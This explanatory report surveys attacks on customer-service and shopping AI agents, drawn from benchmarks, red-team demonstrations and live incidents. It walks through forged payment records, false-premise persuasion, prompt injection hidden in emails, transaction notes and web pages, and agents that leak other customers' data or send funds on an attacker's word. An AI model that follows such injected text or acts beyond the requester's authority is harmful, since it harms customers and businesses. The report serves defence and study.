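An attacker can impersonate a customer, but a genuine customer can also ask for something she has no right to. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a set of simulated attacks on a bank's agent, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who the caller is, from authorisation, which establishes what that caller may do. The bank in these simulations accepts a caller who gets two of four personal details right. A thief with stolen details can pass that test, so it should not be enough for a risky action such as a change of PIN.

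Pai and Xian also wrote ten cases in which the request meets every condition but one. For example, a caller asks for a cash-machine limit $10 above the maximum, or wants to use a new role on an account before a 48-hour waiting period ends. Ordinary code handles such comparisons easily, but a model has to find the right rule and the right number in the account, then detect that they conflict, while a plausible caller presses it to hurry.

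In Anthropic's Project Vend, a model ran a small real-world shop, and employees persuaded it to make exceptions and give them discounts. They didn't need to forge a record, because the model had the authority to set prices. A minimum price in the shop's software would have limited the losses, but it wouldn't have determined which customers deserved a discount.

A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term is older than language models, but it fits agents that have wider access than their customers. In an example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a user persuaded a simulated medical assistant to fetch and disclose another patient's records. The assistant was allowed to read those records, so the records system had no basis for blocking the request.

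The attacker can also be a third party. *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a hypothetical attack in which a supposed discount website contains hidden instructions for shopping agents. A customer's agent visits the site to look for a coupon and adds a $100 gift card for the attacker to the order. The customer approves the total without seeing the extra item. Unit 42 did not test this scenario, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. If the attack worked, the shop's own checks would probably not help, because the customer would have approved and paid for the order.

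### A free ticket, step by step

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes, from start to finish, an attack that uses a faked precondition against Varda, a fictional travel agent that can search for flights, take payments and issue tickets. Amit works for Akamai, which published the scenario in July 2026 and sells a product to detect such attacks. The scenario explains how the attack could work, but Amit reports no success rate, so it is not evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

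The attacker first makes requests at the edge of what Varda permits and studies the wording of its refusals, learning that a booking needs a successful payment on record. The attacker then asks further questions to learn the names of Varda's tools and the information each one needs. The booking tool requires a flight offer identifier and a payment identifier. Finally, the attacker makes a small genuine booking and asks to see the payment tool's output, which shows what a real payment record looks like.

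The offer identifier expires, and the false payment has to match the fare exactly, so the attacker searches for a flight just before the attack and finds one for $602.24. He then adds to the conversation a payment result in the correct format, with an invented payment number, and a message in Varda's style that acknowledges the payment. The experiments with role labels showed that a model may judge who wrote a text more by its style than by its label. The attacker then asks for the ticket.

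The table follows the state of the system. The last two rows are alternative endings.

| Event | Payment ledger | Context | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds a flight | No payment | An offer at $602.24 | None |
| The attacker adds the false record | No payment | The offer and an approved payment of $602.24 | None |
| The model finds the rule satisfied and requests a ticket | No payment | The same, plus a request with the invented payment number | None |
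| Ending 1: the booking service accepts the request unchecked | No payment | A confirmation | One unpaid ticket |
| Ending 2: the booking service looks up the payment | No payment | An error, because the payment does not exist | None |

The ledger is the same in every row because the attacker changes only the context. The false payment affects the bookings only because the booking service accepts the model's request without checking it. In the second ending, the false payment misleads the model just as it does in the first, but the airline loses nothing.

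Amit recommends that the booking service check the payment number against the payments database. The details of that check matter. If the service tests only whether the number exists, a passenger who has paid $40 for a suitcase can supply that genuine number and fly for $40. A sound rule would need several conditions:

issue the ticket only if the payment is approved, belongs to this booking, covers the fare and has not paid for another ticket

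The service also has to check the payment and mark it as used in a single operation. Otherwise two requests sent at the same moment could both pass the check, and one payment would buy two tickets. Programmers dealt with this kind of error in web shops long before language models existed.

The attacker may not need to type the false record. Amit points out that one part of Varda reads outside websites to plan trips, so a web page could bring the same text into the context. The lookup would stop this attack too, since it doesn't depend on where the false record came from.

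### How well do agents follow rules when nobody attacks them?

An agent that misapplies rules for honest customers will probably do worse with dishonest ones. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench to test agents with honest customers. For the airline tests, they built a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, wrote a policy for the agent to follow, and prepared 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct final state under the policy.

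GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 35% of the airline tasks and 61% of similar tasks for a shop. On the same 50 airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 54.0% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30.0% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by booking the wrong flight or leaving out information the customer needed. It can also break a rule while completing the task. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that returns an item without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires, even though the final database is correct.

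A company also needs to know whether the agent gets the same case right every time. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that it succeeds in all of k attempts is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An attacker needs only one success, so the matching measure for attacks that succeed in c of n trials is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

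An assistant's inconsistency hurts the company with both honest and dishonest passengers. Suppose the airline assistant handles an honest request correctly in two of four trials and lets a dishonest one through in two of four. The chance that it serves the honest passenger correctly twice in a row is C(2, 2) / C(4, 2) = 1/6. The chance that the dishonest passenger succeeds at least once in two attempts is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6.

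In the shop tests, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt at a task, but it succeeded on all eight of eight attempts only about 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the rate for eight attempts would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent must have handled some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. An attacker who can find the tasks it usually fails has a much better chance than the average suggests.

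### Customers who try to cheat

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) turned τ-bench into a security test. To find tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, the researchers ran an agent with no policy on all 50 airline tasks and inspected the actions that differed from the correct ones. They found 20 cases, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the forbidden action.

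The attacker, CRAFT, consists of several language-model agents. One picks out the rules relevant to the request, and another invents a premise under which the rules would allow it, for example that the passenger bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight. A third lists facts to withhold, such as the passenger's change of plans. The last exchanges messages with the target and adapts to its replies.

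In this laboratory test, with GPT-4o as both attacker and target, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50.0%, and an ordinary simulated customer who wanted the same thing succeeded in 42.5%. A well-known jailbreak prompt did worse than the ordinary customer, at 35.0%. Nakash and colleagues observe that an agent that detects bad intent usually refuses firmly, which ends the attack, and a jailbreak prompt makes the intent obvious.

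CRAFT's success seems to depend mostly on the false premise. Without the agent that invents it, the success rate fell to 46.6%, close to that of the ordinary customer. Without the agent that studies the policy, it fell to 55.0%. Removing the advice on what to conceal made almost no difference (67.5%). Small gaps mean little with only 20 cases and four attempts at each, but the first two are large.

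Over four attempts, CRAFT succeeded at least once in 17 of the 20 cases, compared with 12 for the ordinary customer. It failed every time in the other three, so some combinations of rule and request are much safer than others.

The kind of rule also appears to matter. For the shop, Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity with a tool before any sensitive action. CRAFT got GPT-4o to break this rule in only 2.5% of attempts, probably because the shop agent had a definite step to carry out, whereas the airline cases depended on claims the agent could accept without checking. But Qwen2.5, an open model with about 70 billion parameters, broke the rule in 31.7% of attempts.

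CRAFT receives the airline's full policy, which few real customers have. Part of such a policy is often public, and prompt inversion or patient questioning may reveal some of the rest.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025), a laboratory study, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 100 scripts in which customers of ten kinds of service try to get something they aren't entitled to. Airline support was the easiest target. The most reliable technique was to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and have the model put them together. Zhang scored only the first written reply, and the models had no tools, so the results measure how readily a model promises a concession.

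Human attackers invent methods that a simulated customer may not. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their instructions in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its instructions repeatedly. Some settings involved financial and customer-service agents, but others tested whether a model would produce harmful text, which has little to do with business rules.

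| Target | Typed by the user | Hidden in data the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions through tools | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Disclosure of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| All targets | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are percentages of all sessions, including failed experiments, so they understate what someone with a working method could do. When the organisers ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, most models broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks also transferred between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant.

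The gap between the two columns suggests that the airline has more reason to distrust a passenger's email or a web page than text typed into the chat box. The comparison isn't exact, because the two kinds of attack did not have all the same targets.

### Results on current models

The models in the competition are several generations old. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulated shop with 33 tools. They wrote 17 attack stories and varied the names, orders and amounts to get 153 cases. In every case, the agent's policy explicitly forbids what the customer wants. GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer and, unlike CRAFT, cannot see the policy, so it has to work out the rules from the agent's replies.

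Once the customer runs out of tactics, she asks for something the policy does allow, if such an option exists. An agent that doesn't provide it also fails the test, so the overall failure rate of 28% to 48% combines two very different problems, which the table separates.

| Model | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Allowed request left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 24% |
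| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 25% | 24% |

The second column hardly varies, so nearly all the difference between the models is in how often they break rules. The three stronger models clearly break rules less often than the other three, but the ranking within each group is unreliable. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues accounted for there being only 17 stories, the margin of error on one model's overall failure rate was about 18 percentage points either way.

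Claude Opus 4.8 also faced a customer who wanted store credit sent to a new address and claimed that a supervisor had approved it. Over fifteen messages she tried eight approaches, including asking for a manager and suggesting a manually issued code to bypass the records. The agent checked her account, refused each time and finally put the refund on a gift card she already had, which the rules permitted. At a 6% rate of forbidden actions, however, about 60 of every 1,000 such attacks would succeed.

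In a second set of tests, the agents were easier to defeat when the customer made a legitimate, unrelated request before starting the attack, such as changing who would collect an order. The average overall failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Longer conversations without the legitimate request did not have this effect, and resending the full policy just before the attack did not help the two models on which the researchers tried it. They conclude that completing the first task makes the agent more trusting. The increase may include more unfinished requests as well as more forbidden actions, so it should not be read as a 17-point rise in losses.

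Pai and Xian's bank is a harder test, partly because an agent passes only if it avoids every forbidden action, recognises the sign of fraud and, if it hands the case to a person, gives the right reason. Four models passed between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 attacks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best. An agent that blocked a transfer but misunderstood why could still fail, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the caller stole money.

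The agents were worst at spotting money mules, people who move stolen or illegal funds through their own accounts. No model passed more than two of the nine cases. A mule's transfer can look ordinary by itself. For example, a customer may own both accounts but have mentioned earlier that the money is other people's wages. To catch the fraud, the agent has to connect that remark with a later request that meets every formal condition. A back-end check that looks only at the accounts would miss the fraud too.

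Finding the right rule was also difficult. Gemini 3.6 Flash achieved the best score, a 64.5% pass rate, when the search tool returned the relevant policy documents. Its pass rate dropped to 51.0% when it had to find them by itself among 698 documents. The situation at a company with a long rulebook would probably be closer to the second test.

Pai and Xian call their results preliminary. They ran each attack only once. A small language model graded the transcripts with no separate check of the agent's actions, so the grader could have passed an agent that sounded careful while making a forbidden transfer. They also didn't test the agents with honest customers, so the results cannot show whether the more secure agents were just more reluctant to help anyone.

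### Demonstrations on a real platform

Simulated shops and banks do not show whether commercial tools for building agents have the same weakness. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, describes a demonstration on Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees build agents without writing code. Tenable's researchers built a travel-booking agent that could create, read and update reservations, gave it restrictive instructions, and filled its records with invented customers and card numbers.

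The agent needed permission to update reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, but the same permission covered the price field. The researchers used a short injected instruction to get the agent to change a price from $1,000 to $0. The update was a normal use of the tool, and the record system did not distinguish a new price from a new date.

The agent exposed customer records in a similar way. Tenable had chosen a function that fetches one reservation at a time, expecting that each customer would see only their own. When the researchers asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the function once for each and returned all three customers' card details. The function limited how many records one call could return but never checked whether the person asking had a right to see them, which makes this a simple case of the confused deputy problem.

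The demonstration involved no real customer or travel company. Researchers at Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, chose the agent's permissions. Their demonstration shows that such an agent is easy to build on a mainstream platform, but not that many businesses have built one.

Zenity, another security company, built a replica in Copilot Studio of a customer-service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports the demonstration from that year's Black Hat security conference. Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat sent the agent emails that looked like customer queries but contained instructions. The agent revealed its data sources and tools, then emailed him account records from Salesforce, where companies store customer information. No employee had to open a message or click a link.

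Sharbat explained that such agents often filter user input and the reply, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". The replica could look up any account and email any address, and the attack needed only those two permitted functions.

Microsoft paid an $8,000 bounty and changed the product so that Zenity's instructions no longer worked, according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post by one of the presenters. The post adds that Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that an attacker could locate on the internet, though Zenity did not claim that all of them would leak their data.

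Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, doubted that the repair had solved the problem, because an attacker can phrase the same instructions differently. The replica's permissions were also too broad. An agent that answers a customer's email rarely needs records other than that customer's, and if the back end had returned only those, a reworded instruction could not have extracted anyone else's.

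## What has happened on live services?

By December 2026, attackers had caused confirmed losses on at least two live services. They took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant, and they got a payment bot to send cryptocurrency out of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In both cases the software carried out requests without checking whether the requester was authorized to make them, so the attackers did not need to break into a database or steal a key.

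The evidence for other cases is weaker. The table runs from confirmed losses to probable hoaxes.

| Case | Evidence | What the model did | What the application let through | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2026 | Confirmed loss: the company's notices to US states | Handled requests for password resets | Reset links to addresses that were not on the account | Control of up to 20,225 accounts |
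| Grok's wallet, 2026 | Confirmed loss: the payment service and a public blockchain | Decoded a payment order and published it | A transfer based on a chatbot's public reply | Tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, of which 80% came back |
| Fake software library, 2026 | Attempted attack: a security company's report | Four of 26 models paid in a test | Unlimited spending by the test agent | None shown |
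| bunq, 2026 | Flaw found by authorised testers | Showed a phishing message to the customer | A stranger's text in the context | None reported |
| Customer-service agents, 2026 | Flaws found by authorised testers, who received bounties | Acted for people posing as customers | Requests from unverified senders | None reported |
| Two Slack agents, 2026 | Flaws found by authorised testers | Fetched data and posted messages for the wrong people | Access beyond the employee's own | None reported |
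| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Screenshots, after which the dealer shut the chatbot down | Promised a car for $1 | Only the promise | None |
| British shop, 2026 | Unverified: the owner's anonymous post | Invented an 80% discount code | An order with the code in the comments | None, apart from the owner's time |
| McDonald's and Chipotle, 2026 | Probable hoaxes | Supposedly wrote program code | Nothing confirmed | None |

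### Takeovers of Instagram accounts

People locked out of their Instagram accounts could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link. The business rule was to send the link only to an address already on the account. Meta explains in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that a bug prevented the system from checking this properly. Anyone could name an account, give a new address and receive the link. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

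Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released by pro-Iranian hackers, that shows the method. The attacker appeared to connect from near the account owner's home town, started a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, and it sent a code to that address.

Meta says the assistant worked as intended and blames a separate piece of code. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, compares the attack to tricking a human support employee. Both descriptions can be right, since an employee who relied on the same broken check would also have sent the links. It is less clear how much the model contributed, because Meta does not say in its letter whether a plain web form could have sent the same request to the same code. If it could have, this was an ordinary software flaw that attackers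 happened to reach through a chatbot.

Meta gave the total as 20,225 people in its filing for the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It dated the breach to 17 April, 44 days before it discovered the problem on 31 May. The total is best read as an upper limit, because Meta told Nebraska that its count there may include owners who got back into their own accounts. The Decoder calls the figure both a minimum and a maximum, but only a maximum fits Meta's explanation.

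Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars, but they are the only source for that figure. They had access to private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta does not know what personal information they read.

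Meta reports that it disabled the assistant and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it identified the attack. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites reports from two days later that more users were losing access and that members of the hackers' channels claimed the method still worked. This is weak evidence that the repair failed, because those users may have been slow to notice an earlier takeover and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to boast.

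### Tokens sent from Grok's wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing instructions in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok has an X account, so it had a wallet too, although Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered it.

The attacker seems to have prepared the wallet first. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the wallet received a non-fungible token, a unique digital item on a blockchain, as a gift. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, this kind of token acted as a Bankr membership and expanded the wallet's permission to make transfers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that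 contained a plain order to Bankr's bot, and the bot sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, to the attacker's address.

The attacker did not have to deceive Grok, because decoding a puzzle is ordinary work for a chatbot. The harm occurred because Bankr's bot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. A stranger had composed the text, but it had passed through the owner's account. This is prompt injection with an extra stage, in which one model's output gives the attacker's words the authority they need to work on another system. The researchers who got an ElizaOS bot to send real money used their own bot and a tiny sum, whereas this attack targeted a public service and involved a large sum.

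Bankr reported the transfer on 4 May 2026, and anyone can inspect the transaction on the blockchain. The use of Morse code is less certain, because CryptoSlate could not examine the original post, which had already disappeared, and relied on other people's written accounts of it.

CryptoSlate valued the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and BeInCrypto at about $150,000. Bankr's developer, 0xDeployer, said that 80% had been returned and that the service would discuss the rest with the token's community. At those prices, the remaining 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000. Nobody could reverse the transfer, so the recovery depended on the attacker's willingness to return most of the money.

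An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok so that one model could not inject commands into another. When Bankr rewrote the agent, it left this rule out. The developer says a stronger version of the rule is now in place.

### Websites that ask agents for money

Criminals have also set traps for other people's agents, though none has yet been proven to work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a website that posed as documentation for a Python library. The site's creators filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it.

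The page contained instructions, outside its visible part, for agents to fix the error by buying a $3 developer licence. The same claim appeared in the structured data that websites supply to search engines, which an agent might treat as more reliable than ordinary text. The page offered a card payment or a transfer of about 0.0012 ETH, after which its code generated a worthless licence key. Zscaler traced ten similar projects to the same account on GitHub, a site for sharing program code. Others in the group were set up to collect small payments for settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses, SC Media reports.

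To test the trap, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when run on four of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That is 15% of the models, but the share of deployed agents that would pay could differ, because some of these models probably run many agents and others hardly any, and many real agents have a spending limit or no means of payment.

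The attacker's wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the website requested. Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person rather than an agent, because the page also showed its payment options to human visitors. Amit Banker, a director of research at Zscaler, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the requested sums small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits of typical agents.

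OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, nevertheless states that the attacks led to financial losses. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's evidence doesn't support it. A researcher who used the monitor to count incidents would include a theft that nobody has shown to have happened.

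Zscaler found a second website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for models to rank the fake address first in answers about DeBank. None of the 26 models accepted the site as genuine when the real one was also in the context. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the context included other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the context included only the fake page. Having the real site for comparison protected the models well, much as genuine records protected the hospital agent with a poisoned memory.

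The links that companies have used to plant recommendations in assistants' memories are attempts of the same kind, with an equally uncertain effect.

In some incidents with AI in the headline, attackers used AI as a tool rather than attacking an AI system. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) covers a warning from CERT-In, India's computer-security agency, about attackers who abuse trusted business processes. The money was apparently real, but the attackers didn't deceive an AI system, so the case isn't evidence about attacks on deployed models.

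### Flaws that testers found with permission

Authorised testers can show that an attack works on a live service before it harms anyone. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes such a test on bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Both authors work for Blue41, the security company that ran the test.

When a bunq customer asks the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the software adds the transaction records to the assistant's context, including descriptions written by whoever sent the money. Testers transferred €0.02 to an account and put a prompt injection in the description. When the account holder asked a routine question, the assistant presented a request to log in again as if it came from the bank. Such a message is far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appears inside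 the bank's own app and can mention the customer's real transactions.

The bank's existing prompt injection filters caught a crude version of the attack but missed one that resembled ordinary transaction data. Blue41 and the bank then confirmed that new measures had fixed the vulnerability. This was a controlled demonstration, and a thief would still have needed the customer to act on the message.

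This attack only required the assistant to show false text to someone who trusted it. The assistant moved no money and changed no record, so a back-end check on payments would not have caught the attack. Limiting an assistant to read-only access therefore prevents many business-logic attacks, but it would not prevent this one.

An attacker can gain more from a customer-service agent that can change accounts. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes findings that De Ceukelaire presented at DEF CON 34, a large hacking conference. Companies paid him more than $50,000 in bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) for a few weekends' work.

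Many of the flaws concerned identity. An email can contain several sender addresses, and the code that authenticates the message may check one address while the agent looks up the account for another. An attacker could pass the check with his own address and get the agent to act on a victim's account. In other cases, the attacker could exploit the victim's out-of-office reply. These replies usually repeat the subject line of the email they answer, so a forged email could cause the victim's mail system to send the company a genuine message with the attacker's instruction in the subject line.

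Some agents asked for a one-time code before making a sensitive change, and they limited the number of guesses. De Ceukelaire got extra guesses by writing the same email address in a slightly different form, which counted as a new customer. Calling telephone support could also get around the limit, because the phone system might not count attempts made in the chat.

Other findings correspond closely to attacks that researchers had carried out in the laboratory:

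- In a forged-history attack, an email quoted an invented earlier message in which the company approved a $4,200 refund. The support software displayed the quotation as a real message from staff, and the agent took it as approval.
- In a poisoned-document attack, a visitor posted a comment about a promotion code that did not exist. The company's search index copied it along with official help pages, and the agent could then cite it to customers as policy.
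- In a delayed attack, an email told an agent that monitored a support inbox what to do with the next message from a certain service. If the agent remembered this, it could later pass on a genuine login code to the attacker.

De Ceukelaire also targeted the human reviewer. An email can contain both formatted and plain-text versions, so an employee may see a harmless request in the formatted version while the agent reads a harmful instruction in the plain text. Asking a person to approve the agent's action is then less useful, because that person has not seen the instruction that influenced it.

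The bounties are good evidence that companies accepted some of these reports as real flaws, but it isn't clear which ones. Most of the companies are unnamed, and the refund example uses an invented company, so it is uncertain whether anyone approved a $4,200 refund on a live service. Companies also sometimes disagree with a tester about what counts as a flaw. Chrome's security programme declined to fix a related problem in which hidden text in an email could make the browser's AI assistant leak a code while drafting a reply.

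Agents used only by a company's own staff have similar weaknesses. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, presented at the same conference, describes a month-long test of two production agents in Slack, a workplace chat program. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped programmers. The agents could reach systems such as email, video meetings and code storage.

The agents acted through service accounts with wider permissions than the employee making the request, which is the confused deputy problem. In conversations involving several people, an agent lost track of whose data it was handling and disclosed other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. After an employee disconnected GitHub, the agent still had access to it. Prompt injection extracted part of a service account's credentials. The testers also got an agent to post a complete phishing message in a channel that all staff could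 read.

Two of these five flaws, access that survives disconnection and a service account with excessive permissions, are in the software around the agent, so they would exist even if the model behaved perfectly. The phishing message is closer to the bunq case, since colleagues had reason to trust what the company's own agent posted.

### Cars, discounts and free program code

The most famous stories about manipulated chatbots involve smaller stakes than the Instagram and Grok cases. In late 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, put a chatbot based on ChatGPT on its website. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* recounts how Chris White, a software engineer, got it to write code and posted screenshots. Chris Bakke then told it to agree with anything a customer said and to call every answer legally binding. He offered $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe worth more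 than $76,000, and the chatbot accepted.

The dealer did not sell him the car, and the chatbot could not have done so because it had no function for selling cars. The dealer shut the chatbot down, and General Motors issued a broad statement about the need for human judgement without disputing the exchange, so the screenshots are probably genuine. The incident shows only that a model will make an absurd promise when a customer dictates it.

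A similar story from Britain has less support. In February 2026 an anonymous shop owner asked for legal advice on Reddit about a chatbot that had promised a customer 80% off. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa's article for a Syracuse University law journal, bases its account on this post, and the version on the Russian news site Championat gives no sign of an independent source.

According to the owner, the chatbot had answered questions for more than six months and had no power to grant discounts. The customer spent about an hour with it. He praised its arithmetic, moved on to percentages of an imaginary order, and acted impressed until it produced a code for 25% off. He then persuaded it to raise the discount to 80%. The code did not exist, so the shop's software rejected it. The customer instead paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. When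 the owner objected, he threatened to sue. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order.

If £8,000 was the full price, the discount would have cost the shop £6,400. The checkout prevented this by looking for the code in its own records, so the discount the model offered was not valid. A person also read the order before anything left the shop.

Two other stories are probably false. In spring 2026, social-media posts claimed that McDonald's customer-service chatbot would write and correct code for free. An unnamed source told Fast Company that McDonald's had looked into the claim, found nothing to support it, and believed the images were fake. About a month earlier, almost the same claim had circulated about Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokesperson, told the trade publication CIO that someone had altered the image and that Pepper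 did not use generative AI.

Chipotle's denial is stronger than McDonald's because it comes from a named person, not an unnamed source, and includes a technical fact that would make the story impossible. But both companies had an interest in denying the claims, and neither denial is an independent examination of the images.

Fast Company reports that users of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, got past its restrictions in late 2025 and early 2026 and used it as a free general-purpose chatbot. This broke a business rule, since Rufus was there to sell products. Amazon had to pay for the extra computing, but Fast Company gives no figure.

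### Who pays when a chatbot promises too much?

Writers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* alongside the Chevrolet story, although nobody attacked Air Canada's chatbot. When Mr Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, it told him he could apply after the journey, within 90 days. He did so and sent a death certificate, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

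Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information to a customer who had not planted a false record, tried to trick it or asked for anything he believed was against the rules. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot told customers.

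The decision did not establish that a company must honour every promise its chatbot makes. Damages for misrepresentation generally compensate a customer for what she lost by believing a false statement, whereas enforcing a contract would give her what the chatbot promised. Bakke lost nothing by believing the $1 offer, so he would receive nothing in damages, but enforcing a contract would get him a vehicle worth $76,000.

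Hinojosa argues that courts should go further and apply apparent authority, a doctrine from the law on employees and other representatives. A representative has apparent authority when the company's own conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that the company has permitted the representative's act, even if it has not. A chatbot that carries the company's logo and provides customer service on its website looks much like an authorised employee. Hinojosa adds that the company chose the system and can supervise it, while the customer cannot check its answers. She would not let a standard disclaimer remove the company's liability.

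One objection is that companies would delay useful technology or spend too much on compliance. Hinojosa replies that companies already answer for the mistakes of junior employees and automated checkouts, and that customers should not subsidise innovation by bearing the losses from its errors. Her reasoning is persuasive for someone in Moffatt's position, but much weaker for someone who manipulated the chatbot until it said what he wanted.

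Apparent authority depends on what the company did and what a reasonable customer would believe. A chatbot cannot create it just by saying that an offer is binding, especially not when the customer supplied the phrase. Bakke could hardly have believed that a dealer would sell a new Tahoe for a dollar. If the owner's account is accurate, the British customer spent an hour obtaining the discount and saw the checkout reject the code before he ordered. Hinojosa treats the customer's conduct as the reason that case was easy to resolve.

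Many disputes will fall between these examples. Suppose a passenger who says she is bereaved pleads with the airline assistant for twenty minutes, and it waives a $90 fee. She may be honest and persistent, or she may have invented the bereavement. The record of the conversation will matter, and so will the size of the waiver, since an airline might plausibly grant a small one.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal analysis from October 2026, warns that a company may have legal obligations even when its chatbot lacks authority to bind it. A statement that changes no contract may still mislead a customer unlawfully. A customer may also use the chat to dispute a charge, and if the chatbot fails to pass this on, the company may miss a legal deadline. Customers' reliance on a chatbot is not always reasonable, but a company invites more of it by placing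 the chatbot inside a customer's account than by using it to give opening hours on a public page.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies. This trend concerns chatbot errors and does not entitle an attacker to keep a fraudulent refund. The company may still lose the money if it cannot find the attacker or the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit. An account takeover, as in the Instagram case, also harms a customer who did nothing wrong.

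### When the agent works for the customer

A shopping agent reverses these roles, because it acts for the customer and places orders with the shop. If a malicious website deceives the agent, the payment may look properly authorised to the bank.

The US Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) points out that a consumer who gives her card details to another person may have to pay for purchases she didn't intend, because federal limits on liability for unauthorised payments may not apply. The same reasoning could cover software. CBA represents banks, which would otherwise bear some of these losses, but its warning is about a risk to consumers. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, similarly says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility once she has authorised an agent to act. According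 to Kiplinger, in November 2026 American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

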